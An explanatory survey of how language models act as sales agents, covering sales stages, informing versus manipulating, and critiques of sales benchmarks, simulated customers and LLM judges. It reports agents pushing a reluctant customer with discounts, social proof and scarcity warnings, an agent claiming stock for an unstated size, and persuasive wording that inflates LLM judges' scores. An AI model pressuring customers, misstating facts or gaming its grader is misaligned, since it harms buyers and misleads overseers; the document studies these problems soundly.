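# How well language models persuade and sell in conversation

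## What selling asks of a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues, which is enough for it to hold a conversation. Companies now use language models as sales agents, set up to bring a customer to a purchase, a booking or another commitment through conversation. A sales agent may work in a shop's chat window, in a messaging app or on the telephone. Marketing courses call the human version of this work personal selling. Unlike an advertisement, it lets the buyer reply. Ferguson and Zamudio, in *Personal Selling and Sales Management*, define it as two-way communication between a buyer and a seller to make a sale and build a relationship.

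### Two parties with different goals

When a customer asks a support agent to correct a delivery address, the customer and the company want the same thing. Dialogue researchers call this a collaborative task. In a non-collaborative dialogue, according to *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023), the two sides have competing interests but still aim for an agreement, as when they haggle over a price or one asks the other for a donation. A system on one side of such a dialogue cannot simply follow the user's lead. According to *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (2023), it has to pick strategies that lead towards an agreement favourable to its own side.

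Selling fits this description imperfectly. The seller wants an order, while the buyer wants a suitable product, or wants to find out whether there is one, and may leave without buying. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, writing from a company with a commercial stake in the subject, observes that these goals often coincide when the product fits but conflict when it does not, or when a term is unfavourable or a cost uncertain. *SmartSalesBench* (2026), a test for sales agents, gives agent and customer opposed objectives throughout. That probably overstates the conflict in ordinary shopping, since most shoppers already want the kind of product on sale. But buyers can still refuse, which earlier tests of dialogue systems mostly left out. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*, which introduces the SalesLLM benchmark, note that those tests paired the model with a partner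 who had no reason to resist.

### The stages of a sale

Sales training traditionally divides the work into seven steps: prospecting, preparing, approaching the customer, presenting the product, handling objections, closing and following up. Moncrief and Marshall (2005) call this perhaps the oldest paradigm in the field and find that it has changed very little since the turn of the twentieth century. An agent on a website usually starts partway through, when a customer arrives with a question. The lecture notes in UT Tyler's *Steps in the Sales Process* give a shorter sequence that suits this case better, and the invented conversation below follows it closely. In it, a customer is looking for a desk chair in an online furniture shop.

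| Turn | Speaker | What the speaker says | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | She works from home and her back hurts by the afternoon. | Opening |
| 2 | Agent | It asks how tall she is, how long she sits each day and what she can spend. | Finding needs |
| 3 | Customer | 1.88 metres, about seven hours, no more than €300. | Finding needs |
| 4 | Agent | It suggests a chair at €280 whose seat slides forward for long legs. | Recommending |
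| 5 | Customer | She asks whether it really suits someone of her height. | Request for evidence |
| 6 | Agent | It cites the maker's specification, which covers people up to 1.95 metres. | Giving evidence |
| 7 | Customer | €280 is a lot for a chair she has never sat in. | Objection |
| 8 | Agent | She can return it free of charge within 30 days. There is a chair at €210, but its seat does not slide. | Answering the objection |
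| 9 | Customer | In that case the first chair sounds right. | Buying signal |
| 10 | Agent | It asks whether to order the chair for Thursday, and offers a five-year warranty for €40. | Closing |
| 11 | Customer | Yes to the chair, no to the warranty. | Commitment |

The questions in turn 2 let the agent tailor its recommendation and help it establish whether this person is a likely buyer at all. Salespeople call this second task qualifying. eCampusOntario's *The Seven Steps of Selling* describes a qualified prospect as someone ready, willing and able to buy. A customer with €80 to spend would have needed a different conversation, and the shop might have had nothing suitable. Tannenbaum counts "no purchase" among the correct recommendations when nothing fits.

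An objection is a reason the customer gives for not buying, such as price, doubt or lack of need. UT Tyler advises the salesperson to work out whether it comes from a misunderstanding or from a need that has not yet come up. In turn 7 the customer objects to the price but is mostly worried about risk, so the return policy is a better answer than a discount would have been. Closing means asking for and getting a concrete commitment (an order, a booking or an agreed next step), not just a promise to think about it.

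The refused warranty has a parallel in Ferguson and Zamudio's worked example. James is buying a Honda, and the saleswoman uses a whiteboard to show him everything that could break and what each repair would cost. The textbook calls her argument compelling, but James says he will keep the car for only two years and declines. Nothing went wrong in this exchange, yet a scoring scheme that treats every refusal as a failure would give her a lower score than a saleswoman who pushed James until he gave in.

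### Setting up a model to sell

A seller can turn a general-purpose model into a sales agent without retraining it, by giving it written instructions before the conversation starts. *METRO* (2026), a study of strategies in non-collaborative dialogue, includes an example for a model that raises money for the charity Save the Children. The instructions tell the model to guide the other person to a donation as soon as that becomes appropriate, to treat a dollar or two as useful help, and to avoid asking so many questions that progress stalls. A shop would replace the charity with its products and add a list of promises the agent must not make.

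In a small pilot, Tannenbaum gave GPT-5-nano the same facts about invented products under two sets of instructions. The model proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios when told to act as a sales representative, and in two when told to act as a general assistant. It made a clear and correct choice of product in three of the five scenarios under both sets of instructions. Five scenarios with one run each are far too few to generalise from, but the pattern is plausible. Telling a model to sell would make it push for a sale, but there is no obvious reason why it should also make the model better at matching products to people.

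The agent needs facts as well as the goal in its instructions. A model without product data tends to state whatever is usually true of desk chairs. Grounding means giving the model catalogue, price and policy data, so that anyone can check its claims against that data. Typically, a search program finds the relevant entries and inserts them into the text the model reads before it replies. In the example, the height limit and the 30-day return period would both come from these entries.

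The agent needs tools to do anything besides talk. Tools are functions in the seller's other software that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. One tool might check stock, another might add a chair to the cart, and a third might reserve a delivery slot. Many sellers also put filters between the model and the customer. A filter is a set of rules, or a second model, that checks each draft reply and blocks it if, for example, it offers a discount that isn't on the price list or promises that a chair will cure back pain.

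Some developers also train the model to sell. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example conversations, such as transcripts of good salespeople, so that it learns to imitate them. In preference optimisation, they show it pairs of replies to the same message, with one marked as better, and adjust it to make the better kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model holds conversations, each conversation gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates a transcript against written criteria. If the score counts only orders, the training won't teach the model when to advise a customer against buying.

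### Informing and persuading

If the shop's agent sells more chairs than the product page did, customers may have learned that sliding seats exist and that returns are free, or the agent may have charmed them into buying a chair they would not otherwise have cared for. Economists have argued about the same ambiguity in advertising for more than a century. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) traces it to Alfred Marshall, who separated constructive advertising, which tells people what exists and where, from combative advertising, which repeats a message to pull buyers away from a rival.

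Two schools of thought grew out of this. The persuasive view, dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, holds that advertising changes tastes and makes similar products seem different, so customers become less sensitive to price and firms can charge more. The informative view, which gained force in the 1960s, holds that advertising is an inexpensive way to give customers information they would otherwise have trouble finding. This helps them compare products, which increases competition. A third view treats advertising as something people enjoy along with the product, for instance for its prestige. Bagwell concludes from the evidence that no single view holds in all settings.

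To assess whether buyers gain from persuasion, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, distinguish messages that change beliefs from messages that work in other ways, such as through emotion or by changing what people want. In the simplest models, the existence of a message that affects only beliefs cannot leave rational buyers worse off. The effect on buyers' welfare is harder to determine when a message works on emotions or tastes, or when buyers reason badly about what they hear.

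Both accounts predict that advertising raises sales, so a rise in sales does not show which is right. But if an advertisement works by informing, it should have less effect on people who already know the product. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a test of this by the economist Daniel Ackerberg, who matched households' yogurt purchases to the television commercials they had seen for a new brand. For households with little experience of the brand, one more commercial a week had the same effect as a ten-cent price cut. For experienced households, the effect was a fifth of that size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports the information account, provided that the brand did not aim its commercials at programmes whose viewers already liked yogurt.

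Other evidence that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review points the opposite way. A South African lender randomly varied its letters to customers, and a photograph of an attractive woman raised demand for loans about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. The photograph seems to have told customers nothing about the loan. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow caution that an apparently empty feature can still steer attention or act as a signal, so the line between informing and persuading is unclear in practice. The same problem arises with language models. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured sales in randomised trials at a large online retailer, and states that its data cannot separate the effect of informing customers from the effect of persuading them.

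### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Outside the economics of advertising, persuasion usually has a wider meaning, which applies from here on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. This includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them, and manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. The study treats deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation a little differently, as influence towards a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding.

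A sales conversation shows the difference between these wordings. If the specification gives a maximum of 1.80 metres and the agent knowingly says 1.95, that is deception on any account. If the agent asks a customer four times whether she takes her health seriously, many people would call it manipulative, even though it has said nothing false and hidden nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts philosophers' definitions into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds clear cases that each one misses. Nagging and guilt trips, for example, are seldom covert. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) objects that "bypassing reason" also covers far too much, including smiling at a shop clerk or wearing smart clothes to a job interview. Cohen suspects that manipulation may have no definition.

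It is hard to classify a sales agent's reply as manipulative or not when the reply is true but selective. Suppose three chairs would suit the customer and the agent mentions only the one with the largest profit margin. Everything it says may be accurate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that merely selecting information might be manipulative. Any count of manipulative replies therefore depends on the raters' definition of manipulation, and two studies can report different counts without disagreeing about the behaviour itself.

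### What the evidence measures

Research on sales agents reports three main quantities. One is a benchmark score, which comes from running agents through a fixed set of test conversations, usually with another language model playing the customer. SalesLLM, for instance, averages an LLM judge's score for selling technique with a classifier's estimate of buying intent, meaning how close the customer seems to a purchase at the end. Such a test is inexpensive to run, repeatable, and gives every model the same customers, but it cannot show that a person would have bought anything. Akbulut and colleagues make the same point about manipulation, which succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Tannenbaum notes that two benchmarks for business agents, CRMArena and τ-bench, test whether an agent carries out tasks with its tools but do not test persuasion.

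Experiments with human participants measure how much an agent shifts people's choices. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to the agent or to a comparison condition, then record what they choose. Many report a persuasion rate, the share of participants who choose the option the persuader was told to promote. That number means little without the comparison. If 60 per cent choose the promoted chair after talking to the agent and 40 per cent choose it after reading a plain product page, the agent has raised the share by 20 percentage points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the name persuasion rate for a different figure, which divides the shift by the share of people still open to persuasion. Here that share is the 60 per cent who would not have chosen the chair without the agent, so the rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. If only half of the people assigned to the agent had talked to it,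 the same shift would imply a rate of 67 per cent among those who did.

Random assignment lets researchers reasonably attribute the shift to the agent, and they can vary one instruction at a time to see which ones matter. But the results may not carry over to someone choosing a mortgage, because participants know they are in a study, the sums are generally small, and ethics rules forbid researchers to cause serious losses.

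A live trial measures how much revenue the agent adds. The seller offers the agent to a random part of its real customers and compares their spending with everyone else's. This answers the seller's question directly, because the customers are spending their own money on things they will own. The result still depends on what the other customers received. In the chatbot trial that Fang and colleagues describe, those customers received an automatic notice that no customer service was available, so the trial compares the agent with no help, not with a competent salesperson. One shop's extra revenue may also be revenue that a rival lost, which is Marshall's combative case again. Extra revenue also doesn't show whether the buyers were better off. Return rates and customer ratings give some indication, but they miss buyers who regret a purchase and keep it.

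## Simulated customers and how they shape the results

A benchmark's simulated customer is also a language model, working from a written script, so every score depends on both the seller model and the customer model. Su and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese company Bairong, describe in detail how they built the simulated customers for SalesLLM.

### How a benchmark builds a buyer

They started by creating consumer goods, giving a language model five product descriptions at a time from a public collection of Amazon data and having it write new ones with specifications and selling points. Removing near-duplicates left 10,074 products in 33 categories. For finance, they generated 20,000 variants of 300 real products. More than half of the variants were bank deposits, and nearly a third were stocks.

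To create a customer for each product, a program drew an age, an occupation and a city at random, and a language model added motives, worries and decision factors to suit the product. The customer for one fixed deposit is a mechanical engineer from Luoyang, aged 45 to 55, who is saving for retirement and his children's education. He finds current interest rates too low and worries about locking his money away. The seller's script contains the product details but nothing about him, so the agent has to ask about his situation.

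Finally, the customer's script sets how difficult he is to sell to, with a number for his willingness to buy and a short description of how he behaves. Su and colleagues defined five difficulty tiers and averaged the scores of six sales models in each.

| Tier | Preset willingness | Behaviour in the script | Average score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | Motivated, flexible budget, decides quickly | 6.79 |
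| Medium | 0.50 | Has concerns that reasonable evidence can settle | 6.22 |
| Hard | 0.20 | Sceptical and price-sensitive, wants strong evidence | 5.45 |
| Very hard | 0.10 | Corporate buyer with procurement rules, usually postpones | 5.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | Looks for reasons to rule the seller out | 4.98 |

Nothing else differs between the tiers. The two hardest descriptions fit a company buying software better than a person buying running shoes, though the benchmark includes both kinds of sale. The procedure produced 30,074 pairs of scripts, of which the test uses 1,805 (1,000 in Chinese and 805 English versions that passed a manual check).

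### Keeping the buyer in role

Developers train chat models to be helpful, which prepares them poorly to play a reluctant customer. The models tend to give long, formal answers, and sometimes they start to pitch the product or ask how they can help. This failure, in which the simulated customer starts to talk like the seller or an assistant, is called role inversion.

To reduce it, Su and colleagues trained their own buyer, CustomerLM. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on more than 8,000 sales dialogues involving crowdworkers. Then they had the fine-tuned model talk to three sales models while an LLM judge looked for customer turns that were too formal or out of role. GPT-4o and human inspectors corrected these turns. The team paired each original turn with its corrected version for preference optimisation, and 268 pairs were enough.

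In a test on 100 scenarios with three different sales models, GPT-4o inverted its role in 17.44 per cent of its turns as the customer, compared with 8.8 per cent for CustomerLM. UserLM and USP, two other models built to imitate users, did worse than GPT-4o, at 21.55 and 18.76 per cent. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it assessed its own turns as well as those of the other models.

This is a real improvement, but 8.8 per cent is still about one customer turn in eleven. A buyer that stays in role may also still be unrealistic. Su and colleagues had each model predict what the customer said next in conversations it had not seen. On a measure of similarity in meaning, CustomerLM scored 0.59 and GPT-4o 0.57, a small gain from training on 8,000 dialogues. The training and test dialogues all concern securities, banking or funds. CustomerLM is therefore largely untested as a buyer of consumer goods,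 which are the subject of about a third of the 30,074 scripts.

### What happens when the buyer changes

Su and colleagues tested fifteen sales models against both buyers, using the same scripts and scoring. If the choice of buyer didn't affect the results, the two sets of scores would correlate closely. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, they correlate at 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English. With only fifteen models, the English correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

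The ranking changes with the simulated buyer. With GPT-4o as the buyer, DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 share first place in Chinese and Gemini-3-pro comes third. With CustomerLM, the top three are GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-Chat and Doubao-1.5-pro. GLM-4-9B is a small model that ranked eighth with GPT-4o. In English, Doubao drops from second place with GPT-4o to eleventh with CustomerLM. The human salespeople used as the study's baseline faced only the GPT-4o buyer, so their ranking with CustomerLM is unknown.

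Su and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being easier to persuade and CustomerLM resisting longer. Their English scores support this, with an average over all fifteen models of 5.92 with GPT-4o and 5.60 with CustomerLM. In Chinese the averages are almost the same (6.04 and 6.07), so CustomerLM is no tougher overall, but different sellers do well against it. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since each score comes from a single run, but GLM-4-9B's gain of more than a point over about a thousand conversations is unlikely to be chance. Gemini-3-pro and Gemini-3-flash have identical scores with CustomerLM in both languages, which may be a copying error.

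A further experiment by Su and colleagues suggests how the buyers differ. The agent got up to two more attempts at conversations that had ended without a sale. In one, a customer had said of a fitness tracker, "I'll think about it." The agent returned with a limited-time discount, then mentioned other customers who were glad they bought, then warned that stock was running low. CustomerLM, playing the customer, finally asked it to stop sending messages. Doubao's English score fell by 0.34 from its first attempts. The GPT-4o buyer stays polite under the same pressure, so the agent isn't penalized for pushing. Follow-ups can still work with CustomerLM, however. In Chinese, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini-3-pro gained far more from following up with it than with GPT-4o.

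### Does the preset number decide the sale?

Half of the SalesLLM score is the customer's buying intent at the end of the conversation. Because the script tells the customer how willing to be, the score could simply reflect that preset willingness, and the fall from 6.79 to 4.98 across the tiers would then be a result of the script. Su and colleagues report figures from four models, with about 500 conversations per model. Preset willingness averaged 0.33 in conversations that ended in a clear decision to buy and 0.31 in the others. They conclude that preset willingness sets the customer's disposition but does not determine the outcome.

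The reply answers the charge as stated but raises another problem. Suppose that 60 per cent of easy customers bought, falling to 50, 40 and 30 per cent in the next three tiers and 20 per cent in the adversarial tier. With the mix of tiers in the six-model comparison, the preset would average about 0.45 among buyers and 0.28 among the rest. A gap of only 0.02 suggests that adversarial customers, who are scripted to almost never show an intention to buy, bought nearly as often as easy ones. The tiers would then mostly affect something else, such as the judge's opinion of the seller's technique or how much interest non-buyers still showed. Closing rates for each tier would show whether this is so. Without them, a good score against "adversarial" customers is weak evidence that an agent can persuade people who really don't want to buy.

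### SmartSalesBench and the weak buyer

*SmartSalesBench*, from Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, focuses on the buyer's resistance. Its agents try to sell fifteen Samsung phones to twelve customers, each with a budget limit, a main fear and a reason to hold out. Ravi, for example, has 22,000 rupees and is afraid of wasting it. He is scripted to start changing his mind if there is a monthly instalment he can afford. Other customers are loyal to Apple, distrust Samsung's handling of data or think smartphones are too complicated. Certain phrases count as a firm refusal and end the conversation.

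The study ran 13,680 conversations with four small open models, none larger than Llama-3.1-8B. In each conversation, the same model wrote both the seller's and the buyer's lines. The table gives the results for conversations limited to ten turns, and the rates of role inversion from two different parts of the paper.

| Model (both roles) | Conversations ending in a purchase | Buyer resistance (out of 10) | Role inversion, baseline results | Role inversion, model comparison |
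|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | 7.49 | 1.15% | 7.03% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.1% | 7.20 | 0.51% | 12.71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.7% | 6.95 | 0.12% | 8.51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.6% | 6.79 | 0.34% | 13.39% |

Phi-3.5-mini played both seller and customer, and its purchase rate in a second set of runs was 70.7 per cent. Across the models in the table, purchases rise exactly as resistance falls, so a customer who gives in too soon explains that rate at least as well as a persuasive seller does. The paper lists the model's failure as "over-conversion; low resistance". The rule for detecting a purchase may add to the problem, because it looks for eighteen phrases that include "theek hai", Hindi for "all right", which a polite customer might say without meaning to buy anything. Separating the two explanations would require each model to sell to each of the others. SalesLLM comes closer to this,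 because its buyer stays the same while the sellers change.

The results for individual customers also suggest that the buyer's script matters more than the seller's style. The benchmark has five kinds of agent, from a technical adviser to a store manager with more power to give discounts. Four of the five sold to the Apple loyalist in 50 to 52 per cent of conversations, while all five sold to the business owner in 17 to 22 per cent.

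A short limit on the number of turns clearly reduces sales. With Llama-3.1-8B, 10.1 per cent of conversations ended in a purchase when the limit was five turns, 24.2 per cent when it was ten and 22.9 per cent when it was twenty. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, but they don't show that persistence is useless. Conversations averaged 8.4 turns under the limit of ten and 8.3 under the limit of twenty, so customers had mostly bought or left before the extra turns could matter. Calling in the store manager when interest stayed low made no visible difference either, with a purchase rate of 25.4 per cent.

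A high quality score for persuasion on the benchmark is no sign that the agent sells, since the score is lower on average when the customer buys. Conversations that ended in a purchase averaged 5.48 and the others 6.12, a correlation of −0.227. The paper's explanation is that long, skilful conversations earn more credit than quick sales. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the score was highest at the five-turn limit, where conversations were shortest. A simpler explanation is that the customer's resistance makes up a fifth of the score, so a customer who never gives way raises it.

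Several of the paper's results and descriptions are inconsistent. As the table above shows, Phi-3.5-mini has one of the lowest rates of role inversion in the baseline results but the highest in the model comparison, and the two rates differ by a factor of six or more for all four models. The breakdown by agent and customer lists ten pairings with at least 541 conversations each, but at that rate all sixty pairings would need more than 32,000 conversations, over twice the total. The scores come from a single judge model according to one passage and are the mean of three according to another. The main measures in the text are purchases, resistance and role inversion, but the overview table has three others. The paper also excludes some of Phi-3.5-mini's results until someone has checked the transcripts, yet includes them in the tables. The overall link between weaker resistance and more sales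 may well survive a correction, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

### How easily models are persuaded

Phi-3.5-mini is not the only model that is easily persuaded. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and argued for wrong answers over three turns. Afterwards, GPT-4o kept the correct answer in only 27.32 per cent of cases. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first turn, but weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B remained easier to persuade in later turns. Answering a chemistry question is different from deciding whether to buy, but GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B play the customer in the two benchmarks above, and a simulated buyer that gives up correct facts under pressure may also give up a budget limit.

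Other evidence suggests that models can be either too easy or too hard to persuade. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same post, then asked eight models to play the poster and say whether each reply would change their view. The models were wrong in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting arguments that had failed to persuade the poster, while GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting arguments that had succeeded.

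The models also differed from people in which replies persuaded them. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced something new or was worded confidently. The models favored replies that stayed close to the original post, and confident wording had no effect on them. The models' judgments matched one another much more than they matched people's, so a sales agent that does well with several simulated customers may only be exploiting a weakness they share. The labels are imperfect, since a poster may never have read a reply that "failed", and a single reply about an opinion is very different from a sales conversation.

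*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a project of Salesforce and the University of California, Los Angeles, gives 360 simulated customers preferences and dealbreakers for a catalogue of 468 products. The researchers knew which products each customer could accept, so they could check every decision. A correct customer buys an acceptable product if the agent recommends one, and otherwise leaves. Playing the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol decided correctly in 73.1 per cent of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72.3 per cent, while the open models, before any extra training, managed between 42 and 52 per cent. The sales agent's tone could lead the simulated customers to buy products that broke their own dealbreakers, and also to reject products that would have suited them. Real shoppers break their own rules too, so the test measures how well a model follows its script more than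 how realistic it is. Following the script still matters in a benchmark, because if a customer whose script rules out leather buys leather, the agent gets credit for a sale it should have lost.

### Simulated customers compared with real ones

The most direct way to compare simulated customers with people is to give both the same conversation partner. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested a chatbot that promotes environmentally friendly behaviour on about 1,100 people, on models given those people's profiles, and on models given invented profiles. After a chat without personalisation, support for climate policy rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the people, 5 points among the models with their profiles, and 10 points among the models with invented profiles. The researchers had used 15,000 simulated conversations to help choose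 four persuasion strategies, but none of the four clearly outperformed the others with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did the same for customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shop problems to one agent. The agent solved 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulators made the agent's work easier because they tended to give their details at the start and seldom complained. Nearly half of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent, another example of role inversion. More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer.

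The people in that study were also playing a part. They were paid to return a parcel, so they would not decide to keep it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 real conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent talks to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen asked a model to write the parent's next message at three points in each of 374 of these conversations. Another model then sorted the real and simulated messages into five stages, from resisting (0) to deciding (4).

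The simulated messages were on average 0.09 of a stage too keen for parents who later paid and 0.40 too keen for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of their messages, compared with 13.5 per cent for simulated ones. Where a parent wrote "Busy", the model asked how much the offer cost. The share who seemed to be considering the offer was 21.9 per cent among real non-buyers and 40.1 per cent among simulated ones. The share on the point of deciding was 4.3 per cent in both groups, so the simulator overstated non-buyers' interest but did not invent sales.

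The error was largest after a sales pitch, where it does the most harm to a benchmark. After the agent pitched the service, 75 per cent of simulated customers seemed to be considering it, compared with 45 per cent of real ones. After a neutral question, the two groups hardly differed. A developer who tunes an agent on such simulated customers will therefore greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

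### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

Chen tried to fix this by telling the model that it may be bored, curt or uninterested. The average error almost vanished, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly shrank, because the model now resisted too much when playing parents who went on to pay. Chen concludes that better instructions cannot solve the problem.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The simulator has only the conversation so far, while the real parent's next message also reflects a decision the parent may already be making. Even a simulator that matched parents perfectly on average would seem too keen compared with those who later left and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The errors with the new instruction fit this pattern, at +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the instruction may have corrected most of the error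 that could be corrected. Without such an instruction, simulated customers are too keen, at least on this one platform and as judged by another model. SalesLLM and SmartSalesBench write reluctance into their scripts, so their customers may behave more like those given the instruction.

Instructions to sound more human can backfire. When Pruksachatkun and colleagues asked their simulated shoppers for a more casual style, the small model Gemma 3 stopped listing everything it wanted in its first message, but its share of correct decisions dropped from 41.7 to 24.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their own findings, and its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale where people compared with other people score 92.7. Training has worked better for decisions. Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 and then rewarded it for decisions that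 fit its script. It then made 65.2 per cent of decisions correctly on kinds of product it had not trained on, though it still talked in complete sentences, which few shoppers do.

As a cheaper safeguard, Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmark publishers compare agents widely in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds.

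## Scoring a sales conversation

SalesLLM scores each finished conversation between the agent and the simulated customer on a scale, instead of only recording whether the customer bought. A yes-or-no score would not distinguish a customer who nearly bought from one who swore at the agent.

### From transcript to score

SalesLLM gives every conversation two marks out of ten and averages them. One mark is for buying intent, which a classifier rates at one of five levels based on how the conversation ended. The classifier is a small language model trained only to sort conversations into categories.

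| Level | Customer at the end | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clearly buying | 10 |
| B | May want to buy | 8 |
| C | No intention of buying | 6 |
| X | Gives only perfunctory replies | 4 |
| F | Insults the seller | 2 |

Level C includes customers who refuse outright. The levels are two points apart, so the step from possible interest to a purchase counts as much as the step from an abusive customer to a bored one, even though only the first gives the shop a sale.

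The other mark is for selling performance, and it comes from an LLM judge. Su and colleagues define selling performance by four things: whether the customer says they will buy, whether both sides agree on a concrete next step, whether the agent finds out what it needs to know (such as the budget or who makes the decision), and whether it resolves the customer's objections. The judge does not mark these separately and add them up. It reads the agent's goal and the conversation, then returns one whole number from 0 to 10. A 0 or 1 means that the deal went backwards, 4 or 5 means limited progress, 8 or 9 means decisive progress, and 10 means that the deal is closed or as good as closed. The final score is

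score = (buying intent + selling performance) / 2

In the first section's example, the customer ordered the desk chair, so the classifier should put her at level A, worth 10 points. If the judge gives the agent 9, the score is (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5. If she had instead heard about the free returns and the cheaper chair, thanked the agent and said she would keep her old chair, she would be at level C, worth 6 points. The judge might give the agent 4 for limited progress because it learned her height, hours and budget. The score would then be (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 out of 10, even though the shop sold nothing.

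A middling average can therefore hide a lot of lost sales. Suppose one agent sells nothing in 100 conversations, but averages 5.5 because every customer declines politely and the judge always gives 5. A second agent makes 40 sales with full marks and bores the other 60 customers, scoring 4 for intent and 1 from the judge each time. It also averages 5.5. Six models averaged 4.98 against SalesLLM's adversarial customers, which is about what an agent would get if every customer refused and the judge always gave 4. Publishing the share of conversations at level A next to the average would remove the ambiguity, and the classifier already produces the necessary labels.

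The scored examples that Su and colleagues publish don't quite fit their formula. In one, a runner asks for marathon shoes. DeepSeek-Chat asks about weekly mileage and terrain, recommends a shoe and offers to place the order, and the runner accepts. The score is 8.5 with intent at level A, so the judge must have given 7. GPT-4o, selling to a similar runner, keeps asking general questions and scores 4.2 at level C. That would require a 2.4 from the judge, which can only return whole numbers. Perhaps the published scores are averages of several runs. The C label is also odd, because this runner states a $150 budget and refuses nothing in the published excerpt, which sounds more like level B.

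The same arithmetic gives a more worrying result for the fitness-tracker customer who finally asked the agent to stop sending messages. The score fell from 4.74 after the first conversation to 3.80 after the follow-up. The classifier's intent rating dropped from level C to level X, which alone lowers the score by a full point. The judge's mark must therefore have risen slightly, from about 3.5 to 3.6, even though the agent was driving the customer away.

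### Why only the customer's words count

Su and colleagues instruct the judge to credit only progress that shows in the customer's replies. An agent that says a chair is perfect for a bad back gets no credit until the customer agrees or acts on the claim. A proposed delivery date counts once the customer accepts it. An objection counts as resolved if the agent answered it with specific evidence and the customer then seems less worried. The judge should also discount progress the customer made unaided, so an agent gets little credit for taking an order from someone who arrived ready to buy.

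This rule is needed because persuasive writing also works on LLM judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive language, based on Aristotle's rhetoric, to flawed solutions without changing their content, and the judges often gave those solutions higher marks. All the judge models were vulnerable, and combining several techniques made the effect stronger. A sales agent uses persuasive language in nearly every turn, so a judge that marked the agent's own words could easily reward a pitch that didn't interest the customer. The rule should also reduce LLM judges' known bias toward long answers.

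This is sensible, but Su and colleagues defend it by pointing to the design rather than testing it directly. They could test it simply by making the agent's turns more flattering or confident, keeping the customer's turns the same, and checking whether the score changes.

An agent gets full credit for persuading a simulated customer that gives in too easily, even if the judge follows the rule perfectly. The rule therefore makes the choice of simulated customer matter more.

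The customer's agreement also doesn't show that the agent told the truth. In the running-shoe example, DeepSeek-Chat says it has the runner's size in stock, although the runner has not given a size. The runner doesn't notice and places the order. Su and colleagues list over-promising as one reason to lower the score, but a judge that sees only the agent's goal and the conversation has little information for checking the agent's promises.

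### How closely the scores match human raters

Su and colleagues trained one classifier for Chinese and one for English on a total of 19,178 human-labelled conversations. The classifiers assigned the right level to 93.5 per cent of the Chinese test conversations and 92.9 per cent of the English ones. GPT-4o did so for 69 to 82 per cent, depending on the language and on whether its instructions included worked examples.

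An error of one level changes a conversation's final score by one point. If the classifier were wrong 7 per cent of the time, always by one level too high, the benchmark average would rise by 0.07. With GPT-4o's worst error rate, the average could rise by 0.3, enough to reorder many of the models on the leaderboard. The trained classifier is therefore worth using if it is as accurate on conversations between two language models as on its test set.

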